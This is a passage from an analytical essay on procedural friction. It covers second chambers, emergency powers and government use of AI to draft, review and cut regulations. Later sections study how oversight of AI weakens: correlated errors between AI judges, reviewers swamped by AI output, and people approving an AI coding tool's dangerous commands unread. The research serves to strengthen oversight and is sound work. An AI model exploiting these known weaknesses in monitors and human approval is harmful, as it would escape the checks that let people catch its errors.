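The evidence that second chambers keep policy stable is mostly indirect. Testa cites studies linking veto players to slower change in taxes, budget deficits and labour law, but these studies count any institution that can block a law, not only second chambers. Cutrone and McCarty (2008), in *Does Bicameralism Matter?*, try to separate the effects of having two chambers from the effects of features that often accompany them, such as different terms of office and supermajority rules. The US Congress combines all three, so American gridlock is weak evidence about second chambers in general.

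Changes within one place make better tests. In 1987 the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, let its ministers decide many questions by a large majority instead of unanimously. It then passed hundreds of laws and completed the single market within five years. But the governments changed the voting rule because they already wanted a single market, so the change doesn't fully explain this progress.

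In *Bicameralism and Policy Responsiveness to Public Opinion*, Ezrow, Fenzl and Hellwig (2023) studied welfare and immigration policy in 15 democracies. Governments followed shifts in public opinion where one chamber was dominant, but not where both chambers were strong. In Belgium, welfare policy became more responsive after a reform in the 1990s weakened the senate. Belgium also moved powers to its regions during that decade, which may have contributed.

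Some of these results fit veto-player theory less well. Ezrow and colleagues found that it made no difference whether similar parties controlled both chambers, although the theory counts two similar chambers as a single veto player. Getting a bill through two powerful chambers may slow change even when they agree. It is also unclear whether weaker responsiveness is a fault, since second chambers could be filtering out passing moods, as Madison hoped, or blocking changes people continue to want. In a 2016 referendum, Italians rejected a proposal to weaken their powerful senate.

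Research on spending is similarly hard to interpret. Mueller, Vatter and Dick (2021) found that countries with stronger second chambers tend to have less state intervention in the economy and more regional autonomy. But the autonomy could have come first, since regions that were already powerful may have insisted on a strong second chamber. Testa also cites a study by William Heller that found lower deficits where the two chambers disagreed more, perhaps because neither side wanted to give the other an achievement to campaign on. Under Tsebelis's theory, such disagreement should sometimes preserve a high deficit instead.

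Two chambers can also change what lobbyists pay for. In a model by Daniel Diermeier and Roger Myerson, a group that wants a new law has to win over both chambers, while a group that wants to stop it needs only one. This makes it harder to pass laws that would harm the public, but also good laws that companies oppose. When Nebraska voted in 1934 to abolish one of its two chambers, critics warned that the state would become a lobbyists' paradise. Later studies found little sign of this, although one state is weak evidence.

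Veto points can do harm when speed matters, as in the financial crisis of 2008. On 29 September the House rejected a $700 billion rescue plan for the banks, and American share prices had one of their worst days in decades. Congress passed a revised plan four days later, after adding tax breaks worth more than $100 billion. Some changes, such as higher insurance for bank deposits, may have improved the plan. But many of the tax breaks had nothing to do with banks, and they look much like the concessions that Buchanan and Tullock expect hold-outs to demand.

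A second chamber might also improve the quality of laws by catching mistakes. Testa describes a model in which members of the second chamber treat a large majority in the first as a sign that a bill is good, and reject bills that passed narrowly. For this to work, members of the first chamber must vote according to what they know about a bill rather than follow their party.

The second chamber also needs time to read the bill. Brown and Garlick (2023), in *Bicameralism Hinges on Legislative Professionalism*, compared American state legislatures. Some have full-time members and large staffs, while others meet for only part of the year. Second chambers in the better-resourced legislatures were less likely to approve the other chamber's bills, while those in the rest largely approved whatever they were sent. A higher rejection rate is a sign of scrutiny, but it doesn't show that the rejected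 bills were the bad ones.

### The Patriot Act: veto players with the same fear

Six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded the government's surveillance powers. The House approved the final bill on 24 October by 357 votes to 66, and the Senate approved it the next day by 98 to 1. President George W. Bush signed it on 26 October. The bill passed this quickly even though Republicans controlled the House and Democrats controlled the Senate, and either chamber could have blocked it.

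The House Judiciary Committee had unanimously approved a more cautious version early that month, but House leaders replaced it with a text closer to the Senate's. About 16% of the representatives who voted opposed the final bill, compared with 1% of senators, although Madison had expected the Senate to be calmer than the House because it is smaller and its members serve three times as long.

Tsebelis's model can show why the extra veto players did so little. Veto players who share a fear do not prevent a rash law, and once they disagree again they make it hard to repeal. Suppose that higher numbers mean more surveillance, that the law is at 4, and that the three players are again at 2, 5 and 8. Nobody can change the law. Then an attack frightens all three equally and moves each up by 5 points, to 7, 10 and 13. They would now all accept any law between 4 and 10, and they settle on 7. When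 the fear fades and they return to 2, 5 and 8, the player at 8 blocks any reduction in surveillance.

Congress partly avoided this trap by giving 16 of the act's surveillance sections an expiry date at the end of 2005. An expiry date reverses the effect of veto players, because the law then needs their agreement to continue. Like Sweden's second vote, it also lets lawmakers decide again after they have had time to calm down, but it doesn't delay powers that might be urgent.

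In 2006 Congress made 14 of the 16 sections permanent. This weakens the claim that the original vote was mere panic, although some members may have feared the blame if they let a power expire and another attack followed. But in 2015 Congress ended the government's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. The section the government had used to justify the programme lapsed in March 2020, when the House, the Senate and the president failed to agree on renewing it.

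### South Korea: a decree that lasted six hours

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law at about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024. The military then banned all political activity, including the work of the National Assembly, and soldiers entered its building. Some members climbed over a fence to get in. At about 1 a.m. the 190 members present voted unanimously to demand an end to martial law, and Yoon announced at about 4:30 that he would lift it.

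The constitution required the president to discuss martial law with his cabinet before declaring it. Yoon met ministers for a few minutes, but the Constitutional Court later found that they had not really deliberated. The ministers also had no power to refuse. Prosecutors accused Yoon of having planned the decree for months, so a waiting period might not have changed his mind either, and the country needed someone else who could stop him.

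South Korea's parliament has one chamber, and the constitution obliges the president to lift martial law if a majority of all its members, 151 of 300, demands it. Only 190 members were present for the vote on the night of 3 December 2024, so the demand needed the support of nearly 80% of them. Soldiers could have blocked it by keeping out another 40. If the constitution had required two-thirds of all members, 190 votes would not have been enough. A second chamber with an equal say would also have had to assemble that night.

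The rule for removing a president is stricter, since impeachment takes 200 votes. The first attempt to impeach Yoon failed on 7 December because most members of his party stayed away. A week later the assembly impeached him with 204 votes, which suspended him from office, and the Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025. The high threshold makes it harder for a narrow majority to remove a president it merely dislikes, but it left Yoon in office for 11 days after he had sent soldiers into parliament.

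Emergency powers therefore need different amounts of friction at the start and at the end. Martial law could expire automatically unless parliament approved it within a day or two. A president could still respond to an invasion, and the decree would lapse even if soldiers kept members out of the chamber. South Korea's rule worked only because enough members reached the chamber in time.

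## Governments using AI to write, review and cut rules

Lawmaking is slow partly because several people must agree, and partly because it takes work to write rules, check them against existing law and answer objections. Governments now use AI for parts of this work. Some tools search old rules or sort public comments, while others recommend repeals or draft new text. Mistakes matter more in the last two uses, since a drafting tool could put an invented fact into law, while a search tool that misses an outdated rule only leaves it in place.

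Cary Coglianese, who studies regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, remembers when contractors photocopied public comments, cut them up and sorted the pieces by topic, according to Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026). Software began taking over much of this sorting long before ChatGPT. Since 2023, governments have also had language models that can write summaries, recommendations and the rules themselves.

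### Searching old rules in Ohio and Virginia

In 2020 Ohio began using software to analyse every page of its laws and administrative code. Staff then reviewed the results to find redundant and outdated rules, and the state capped the cost at $1.2 million (Chow, 2020). By the end of 2023, the office of Lieutenant Governor Jon Husted credited the analysis with removing 2.2 million words, according to Axios' *Ohio uses AI to eliminate unnecessary words in state administrative code* (2024). That was roughly 13% of the code, which Husted put at about 17.4 million words.

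The tool looked for outdated material, such as references to telegraphs and cassette tapes. A year later, Statehouse News Bureau's *Artificial intelligence axing outdated terms in Ohio regulatory code* (2024) still put the total at more than two million words. Husted has since become a US senator, and his office says Ohio is on track to cut five million words and save tens of millions of dollars (Office of Senator Jon Husted, 2025).

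These are the politician's own figures. Word counts are also a poor measure of burden, because one short sentence can require every restaurant in the state to buy new equipment, and deleting a page about telegraphs saves nobody any time.

Virginia counts regulatory requirements instead, which better reflects what a business or citizen has to do. Governor Glenn Youngkin had told agencies to cut at least 25% of their requirements, and the state's best-known result, a 26.8% cut, came before he ordered an AI review, according to Route Fifty's *Inside Virginia's AI-driven streamlining of regulations* (2025). An adviser to the AI contractor told Reason that staff had gone through the code line by line.

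Virginia's AI pilot began with an order dated 11 July 2025, which *Governor Glenn Youngkin Issues Executive Order 51* (Office of the Governor of Virginia, 2025) announced as the first of its kind in the country. A tool from the startup Vulcan Technologies scans all regulations and guidance for conflicts with state law, duplication and wording that could be simpler. Agencies must also use AI in the reviews they carry out every four years, according to Government Technology.

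Vulcan describes its tool as neutral, "an administrative lawyer in a box". Virginia could test this fairly cheaply by running the tool on the regulations as they stood before the manual review, then comparing its suggestions with what staff cut and what they chose to keep.

### Sorting what the public says

Britain's government has built a tool called Consult, which groups responses to public consultations by theme. In its first live test, in 2025, it sorted more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. Scottish officials also read every response, and the British government reported that they and the tool had found nearly identical themes. Later that year, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results.

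Comparing the tool with people who read everything is a sensible test, though the government was assessing its own product. Agreement on the main themes also doesn't show whether the tool finds rare but serious objections. An engineer may be the only person to point out a dangerous flaw in a rule, and a tool that looks for common themes could easily leave out her comment. A better test for this purpose would count how many such objections the tool found.

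In the United States, agencies must answer significant comments on proposed rules even if few people make them. Stephen Lee (2026) reports in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether each commenter supports a proposed rule, opposes it or is neutral. The Department of Transportation uses AI to sort comments and detect their sentiment. These labels may help staff sort through large numbers of comments. But they also make it tempting to treat comments as votes, which would be a mistake because comments can be faked, as millions were in the 2017 net neutrality proceeding.

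### The plan to delete half of federal regulations

In July 2025, The Washington Post reported on a leaked presentation by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team Elon Musk had led. DOGE wanted to eliminate half of all federal regulations by the first anniversary of President Trump's inauguration. TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law* reported that an AI tool would search about 200,000 regulations for those the law no longer required, and that DOGE expected to find about 100,000. DOGE had therefore decided what share to cut before the tool had analysed most of the regulations.

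Agencies were supposed to finish their own lists by 1 September. According to Engadget's *DOGE is reportedly pushing an AI tool*, DOGE said in the presentation that the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) had already used the tool for decisions on 1,083 sections of its regulations, and that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had used it to write "100% of deregulations".

At HUD, the tool was called SweetREX, after Christopher Sweet, the economics undergraduate who created it. It ran mainly on Google's Gemini model. HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), a set of slides and instructions that the department had to release, shows how DOGE wanted staff to use it. The tool listed every section of the regulations in a spreadsheet and recommended what to keep or delete. Staff could overrule it, but the instructions made deletion "the default case".

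| The tool's finding | If the reviewer agrees | If the reviewer disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| The law does not require this section | Selects "agree", and the section goes | Writes three or four sentences to keep it |
| The law requires this section | Selects "agree", then looks for parts to delete | Writes about one sentence to delete it |

DOGE used friction to protect its preferred outcome by making it more work to keep a rule than to delete it. An employee who had a thousand sections to review and was unsure about one could accept its deletion with a click, but had to write a paragraph to keep it. American law instead requires an agency to explain why it is repealing a rule.

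The tool also checked more than whether the law required a rule. Its nine criteria included whether the costs to private parties seemed to outweigh the public benefits and whether a rule held back innovation. Both are political judgements, and a lawful rule could fail either one. Another criterion came from *Loper Bright*, a 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court told judges to interpret laws themselves rather than defer to agencies. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that a language model could not make reasoned judgements about a decision that broad.

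Once staff had filled in the spreadsheet, the tool would draft a proposed rule and a direct final rule. It would later group the public's comments by argument, and staff would choose which arguments to include in the final rule. Their choice is limited because a court can void a rule that leaves out a significant objection. Lawyers were supposed to edit all the drafts.

DOGE promised time savings of 93%, but this was a forecast that nobody measured. It was based on the assumptions that, for each section of a regulation, lawyers needed ten hours to analyse and answer more than 100,000 comments, and that AI would cut this to 12 minutes. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled 'regulation extermination' tool to HUD* quotes a former Labor Department employee who called DOGE's assumptions about comment review "wildly incorrect" because the work often took weeks, even on rules the department wanted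 out quickly.

One HUD employee said SweetREX had made several errors. A person familiar with the released documents told FedScoop that neither the documents nor the government's published rules showed whether HUD had written or repealed anything because of the tool. HUD did not list SweetREX in its public inventory of AI uses.

HUD withheld more than 100 other documents, partly by claiming that instructions to an AI were confidential deliberations, according to Lauren Harper of the Freedom of the Press Foundation. If courts accept that claim, outsiders may be unable to see how an agency framed its question to the AI, even though the answer can depend on the framing. Democracy Forward, a legal group critical of the administration, has sued HUD and three other agencies for records about AI and deregulation. The agencies denied its allegations in their January 2026 answer in *Democracy Forward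 Foundation v. U.S. Office of Personnel Management* (2026).

### Drafting laws and regulations

The United Arab Emirates has announced one of the broadest plans. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a new office that will use AI to help write laws and suggest changes to existing ones, drawing on a database of legislation, court rulings and government services. Officials forecast that lawmaking will become 70% faster. The country has fewer obstacles that AI would not remove, because it has no elected parliament that can block a bill.

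ProPublica reported in January 2026, based on department records and interviews with six employees, that the US Department of Transportation planned to use its own version of Gemini to write regulations. At a demonstration the month before, a presenter told more than 100 staff that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. One employee recalled him dismissing most of the explanatory text as "word salad".

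The presenter asked the audience for a topic, typed in keywords and got something that looked like a proposed rule. One employee noticed that it seemed to lack the legal text that people would have to obey. According to three people who were there, the presenter was not very worried about invented facts, because staff would catch them.

At a January meeting, Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, said it shouldn't take more than 20 minutes to get a draft out of Gemini. "We don't need the perfect rule on XYZ," he said, according to notes of the meeting. "We want good enough." He wanted to go from idea to a draft ready for White House review within 30 days.

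The department would still have to give the public time to comment, and the White House would still review the draft. But Zerzan's target would leave department experts less than a month to work out what a rule should require and whether it would be safe. The department writes safety rules for aircraft and gas pipelines, so people could die if a rule is merely adequate. It also had fewer people to check the drafts. Since Trump returned to office, it had lost a net total of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers.

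One employee told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule, which was still unpublished at the time. The article did not identify the rule, so readers cannot tell whether it has since been published or how much of the draft survived.

The plan may also have been smaller than Zerzan suggested. He called the department the "point of the spear" of a wider federal effort, but four senior technology officials in the administration said they knew of no plans for AI rule-writing at other agencies. Two of them doubted the claim, and one attributed it to marketing. Still, other agencies have reported similar tools. The Treasury has one that finds regulations to rescind and drafts the documents, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026).

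The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) has since adopted a policy on using AI. When staff use AI for a final action document, a "qualified and responsible employee" must review and validate the results. This is independent-party friction, but the policy doesn't specify how long the review should take or what the employee must check. The department can also grant waivers if an office has a compelling reason.

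The same policy has the department delete AI prompts and outputs after seven days. Staff must first copy anything that counts as an official record into another system. Anything they miss will be gone long before anyone can sue over the rule, since lawsuits normally come after an agency publishes the final version. The policy is dated 26 August 2026, but its effective date still reads "July XX".

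### Comments written by machines

People can also use AI to write comments for public consultations. In 2019 a Harvard student, Max Weiss, used a language model to submit 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, more than half of all the comments the federal website received on the proposal. In a later test, people did no better than guessing when they tried to tell these comments from genuine ones. Weiss told the agency what he had done so that it could disregard them. Language models have improved a great deal since, so it is probably no longer possible to spot such comments by their style.

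The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution in much of Southern California. In June 2025 its board narrowly rejected a proposal to move households away from gas furnaces and water heaters, after receiving more than 20,000 comments against it. The Los Angeles Times later reported that the comments had come through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns. When the district's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written the messages and knew nothing about them.

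Three people are too few to show what share of the 20,000 comments were false, and the board may have rejected the proposal for other reasons, such as its cost to households. But the staff's check was useful and inexpensive. An agency could roughly estimate the false share by contacting a few hundred randomly chosen senders and giving them an easy way to reply. It would have to allow for people who don't reply, since they may be more or less likely to have written their comments than those who do.

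A comment written with AI can still be sincere and useful. For example, a tenant who writes poorly may ask a chatbot to explain her problem with a housing rule. In 2021, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that recommends improvements to government procedure, similarly distinguished between mass comments, computer-generated comments and comments sent under someone else's name. It recommended letting people whose names were misused ask agencies to remove the comment or take their name off it, though this helps only those who find out about the misuse.

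Members of the public also cannot know whether an agency's software will pass on their comments. In 2025 DOGE staff asked ChatGPT to decide, in fewer than 120 characters, whether humanities grants fell under the diversity programmes that officials wanted to end. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights told a panel in July 2026 that officials could just as easily filter out comments mentioning race or gender. No agency is known to have done this.

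### Why supporters want faster rulemaking

Supporters of these projects want to use AI because nobody can read 17 million words of state regulations, and agencies have little reason to look for old mistakes when new rules already take years. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright* argues that AI could show staff where to look by finding duplicated rules and rules that depart from what Congress ordered. Husted has introduced a federal bill on this model. A tool would refer old passages to the agency that wrote them, and the agency's experts would decide what to do. The bill would also create a faster procedure for undoing burdensome rules, which would remove some of the protection that the experts' review provides.

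This argument is strongest for search tools. If a person reads every passage the tool finds before deciding on it, a false alarm wastes a few minutes. Americans for Prosperity Foundation supports searching with AI but warns that a court could strike down a final rule containing errors, even minor, easily corrected ones.

AI could also help people outside government respond to proposed rules. Public interest groups often stayed silent on EPA's toxic air pollution rules, presumably in part because analysing long technical documents is expensive. A small group could have a model summarise a proposal, find the assumptions behind its cost estimates and draft a comment. An essay on the legal blog Notice & Comment mentions wider public participation among the benefits that proponents expect. But industry can use the same tools, and it would still have data on its own factories that other groups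 couldn't get from a chatbot.

Faster drafting could also bring in protections sooner, for example if a workplace safety standard that now takes seven years took five. Bagley's complaint that procedure favours existing law applies to new safeguards as much as to repeals, so AI drafting doesn't inherently favour deregulation. SweetREX favoured deregulation because DOGE set its search criteria and told staff what to assume.

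### Whether an AI-drafted rule is lawful

The Administrative Procedure Act does not forbid agencies to use AI. Judges normally review whether the agency considered the important issues and gave reasons that fit the evidence, not who wrote the first draft. They could therefore strike down a rule because it relies on an invented study or a misread law, whether a person or an AI drafted it.

It is less clear how much of the thinking a person has to do. Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, argues that an agency can't meet its duties just by approving or proofreading a model's output; someone must independently confirm that the reasoning is complete and reliable. That might take about as much human judgement as an ordinary rule, which would eliminate much of the promised time saving. Ascher, a lawyer at the advocacy group Governing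 for Impact, calls these arguments reasonable but untested. In August 2026, former officials were still warning of possible court defeats.

A challenger would also have trouble proving that nobody at the agency had thought the rule through. Courts are reluctant to question officials about how they reached a decision, so a polished explanation might hold up in court even if the official who signed it had barely read it. Internal documents, such as records of Zerzan's remarks, could help, but agencies rarely have to hand them over.

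Some critics think the models themselves create a legal problem, because officials cannot see which factors a model weighed and so cannot be sure it ignored the ones the law excludes. The Center for Progressive Reform's *FAR from the APA* points out that agencies often build on models from private companies. Under the standard terms for buying commercial products, the government generally can't require a company to disclose how it trained a model. The full version of the essay, on Notice & Comment, concludes that agencies generally cannot buy a model this way and still comply with the Administrative Procedure Act.

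That conclusion seems too strong for many uses. Officials cannot fully know a colleague's reasoning either, and the law has never required them to. If a model finds two duplicate rules and a lawyer confirms that they are duplicates, it makes no difference how the model found them. The objection is stronger when the model makes a judgement that nobody can easily check, such as whether a rule's costs outweigh its benefits, and staff accept it by default.

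The Administrative Conference has mostly recommended openness. Public Citizen, a consumer group, cites the Conference's advice that agencies might prioritise transparency to make their AI systems legitimate and easier for others to review. In 2023 the Conference added that if an agency's algorithmic review of old rules leads to a new one, the agency should explain how the algorithm contributed to the decision. Agencies do not have to follow these recommendations.

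Public comments would be a more useful check if agencies disclosed when a model had drafted the explanation for a rule and what prompt they had used. Commenters would know to look up every study the explanation cited, and could see from the prompt whether the agency had asked an open question. An agency has less to fear from disclosure if its staff have already done the same checks.

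## What AI does to delay, effort and second approval

AI removes much of the friction that comes from effort, but it leaves mandatory waiting periods formally intact. For example, it can draft a regulation in minutes, but a 60-day comment period still takes 60 days. A second AI model can check the draft, but the value of that check depends on how different the two models are, and it adds little if they make the same mistakes.

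### When effort stops showing commitment

A job application tailored to the job used to be a good sign that the applicant was serious, because it took time to write. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) examined this signal on Freelancer.com, where employers post one-off coding jobs and freelancers reply with a short proposal and a price. The study used a language model to score how well each proposal fitted the job, and click data to measure how long the freelancer had spent on it.

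Before language models were common, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored helped a freelancer as much as cutting the price by $26, on a site where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to pay for tailoring, since it reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the freelancer would finish the job. Once freelancers had AI, employers became much less willing to pay for tailored proposals, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the freelancer they hired would succeed.

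Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market as if proposals carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The overall economic loss was only about 1%, partly because freelancers no longer spent time writing proposals. These are simulated results for an extreme case, not measurements from after ChatGPT's release, and they leave out other effects of AI, such as making weaker coders more productive.

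Requiring effort screens people well only if the task is easier for the people it is meant to select. In a made-up example, a tailored proposal is worth $20 to any freelancer, but writing it takes $10 of a good coder's time and $30 of a poor one's, so only the good coder writes one. If AI cuts the cost to $1 for both, both write one, and receiving a proposal no longer helps the employer tell them apart.

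Friction in public benefits often keeps out people who qualify. Suppose health coverage is worth $100 a month to each of two people who qualify, but they must report their activities to keep it. Reporting costs the healthy person $20 in effort and the sick person $150, so only the healthy person reports, and the sick person loses coverage. If an AI assistant cuts these costs to $5 and $30, both keep their coverage. Many people in Arkansas did not know whether the state's Medicaid work requirement applied to them, and a chatbot could often have told them.

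AI could also help the woman in the earlier subscription example, who kept postponing an unpleasant cancellation. It would not have taken much to make her cancel immediately, so an assistant that did most of the work would probably be enough.

These gains will not reach everyone. A chatbot is no use to people without internet access, and one that misreads the rules could lead someone to make a false declaration. A company that profits when customers give up can replace an easy form with a phone call or a visit. AI also makes dishonest claims easier to make, so an agency that relied on long forms to discourage fraud will need to check claims against wage records or other evidence.

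### The same wait with less attention

A 72-hour wait for a gun gives the buyer as much time to calm down as it did before AI, but other waits may work less well. For example, a fraudster who once had to keep phoning a victim during a 24-hour payment hold could have AI software message the victim every hour.

When a waiting period is meant to give other people time to examine a proposal, its usefulness depends on how much they have to read. Suppose a department has 4,000 hours a year for reviewing drafts. If it produces 40 drafts, each gets 100 hours. If AI lets it produce 400, each gets 10, even though no deadline has changed. AI tools would have to make reviewers ten times as productive to keep reviews equally thorough. The department could instead keep 100 hours for each of the 30 riskiest drafts, but the other 370 would then get less than three hours each, and someone would have to identify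 the risky ones before reading them closely.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company where something similar happened. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

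Developers started using AI at different times, so He and colleagues could compare each one's output before and after, with developers whose AI use had not changed as a control. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started and kept growing with use. Their main estimate is that AI had raised output by 46% by April 2026. Average output had risen from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month, but that increase also reflects company-wide changes.

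The company ended up with 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| A human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

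The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers had more to read overall, and they do not seem to have been more lenient towards AI-written code. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review as others by the same author in the same month, and they drew about 9% more comments.

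Code quality did not drop sharply. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell slightly, from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell a little. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

These measures could still miss a good deal of harm. A steady merge rate is weak evidence against harm when reviewers have become less thorough. Reversals per developer rose by about 40%, although total output grew faster. Somebody also has to notice a fault before reversing the change that caused it, and fewer people were reading the code. He and colleagues had no data on security holes, outages or how hard the code will be to maintain, so the harm from less thorough review may be small or may not have appeared yet.

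### Models that make the same mistakes

A company can try to make up for a shortage of reviewers by having one AI model check another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how independent such checks are, using answers from more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. Models shared more errors when they came from the same company, and more accurate models shared more errors even when different companies had built them.

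Because of these shared errors, an AI checker marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer itself. As a result, each model in these tests overrated models weaker than itself.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had ranked people independently at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so not all of the agreement between models was error. But applying to 20 employers gave people far fewer than 20 independent chances.

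Newer models have not removed the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two answers was better and compared their choices with trusted labels. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, the panel provides about as much statistical information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges.

| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
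|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Google Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All six leading models and the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Three leading models from three companies were therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a similar result with nine models. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case.

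With an error rate of 8% and a correlation of 0.56, the earlier formula for correlated checkers implies that a second leading model would catch about 40% of the first one's mistakes, compared with 92% if their errors were independent. A small open model would catch about 55%, because the correlation between leading and small models was only 0.07, but it would also object to about a third of the leading model's correct answers. Choosing a checker only because it is different could therefore overwhelm people with false alarms.

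Giving the checker different information may help more than buying a better model. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) describes an AI judge that was given only an answer about the average cost of adding a second floor to a house, without the source. It found nothing wrong in three separate attempts. Judges that cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest one did not make up for the missing source.

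The evidence for mixing models in review is weaker. Song's *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) tested this on 30 pieces of code and text with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that had written the pieces found 42.7% of the errors, and replacing one of them with a review by a different model raised this to 56.7%. Two reviews by the strongest outside model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may come from that model's ability rather than from mixing. Song could not verify some of the records.

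### People who approve without looking

People often pay very little attention to an AI system's requests for approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can run commands on a user's computer, and in manual mode it asks permission first. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are harmless, so that figure alone does not show carelessness.

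Anthropic had a research firm run coding sessions with 1,053 paid testers to find out whether people would notice a bad approval request. In each session, the firm replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

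Adding a person to the classifier would have helped little in this test, because the testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed. If the testers' misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less to lose than someone working on their own files. The experiment also used only dangerous commands, so it does not measure how often the classifier would block harmless ones. But ordinary users were not very careful either. About 62% had at some point bypassed permission requests or turned them off for a type of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with requests off.

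The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. They seem to pay more attention to a meaningful choice than to another routine command.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work. The deregulation tool at the US housing department also made corrections take extra work.

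Evidence from open-source software is less clear. In the AI projects covered by *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests that did show signs of it. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it.

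### Two people for a face match

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act will soon prohibit anyone from acting on a match from a remote biometric identification system until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. Those people must have the necessary competence, training and authority. According to the European Commission's *Recital 17*, such systems identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database. An example is a camera that compares passers-by with a police watch list.

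According to Statewatch's *Annex I*, the rule does not cover systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, so a passport gate would normally fall outside it. EU or national law can also waive the second check for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if lawmakers consider the check disproportionate. A second check could be too slow when the police are looking for a kidnapped child, but a false match in these areas can also deprive someone of her freedom. A country that uses the exception broadly would remove much of the protection.

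The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act and postponed the requirement to 2 December 2027, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

The Act's explanatory text, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows the two people who check a match to work for the same organisation, and one of them can be the person operating the system. If both see the same blurred picture next to the same high similarity score, they may well make the same mistake. The second check would be more independent if that person had to pick the suspect out of several similar faces without knowing which one the system had chosen, but the Act does not require this.

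### How to preserve the protection

Lawmakers can set minimum times by law, including a minimum comment period, which the Administrative Procedure Act lacks. This would prevent an agency that drafts faster from also giving the public less time to respond. But a 60-day minimum protects people less if an agency publishes ten times as many proposals, so the law could also limit how many are open for comment at once. Agencies would still need an exception for emergencies, and some would probably overuse it.

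An institution can also make a named official responsible for each approval, so that the official's effort replaces the effort AI has spared the applicant. A signature alone is not enough, as the nurses' double checks showed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists stronger measures, including having people record their own judgement before they see the AI's and requiring reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing. Reviewers could have AI write those reasons, so an auditor should sometimes ask them to explain a decision in person.

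When AI systems both draft and check a document, the two systems should use different models and different information. For a proposed regulation, the checker could receive the law and the original studies and work out what these support before it sees the draft's explanation. Planting errors would show how often both models miss the same ones, which matters more than whether different companies made the models.

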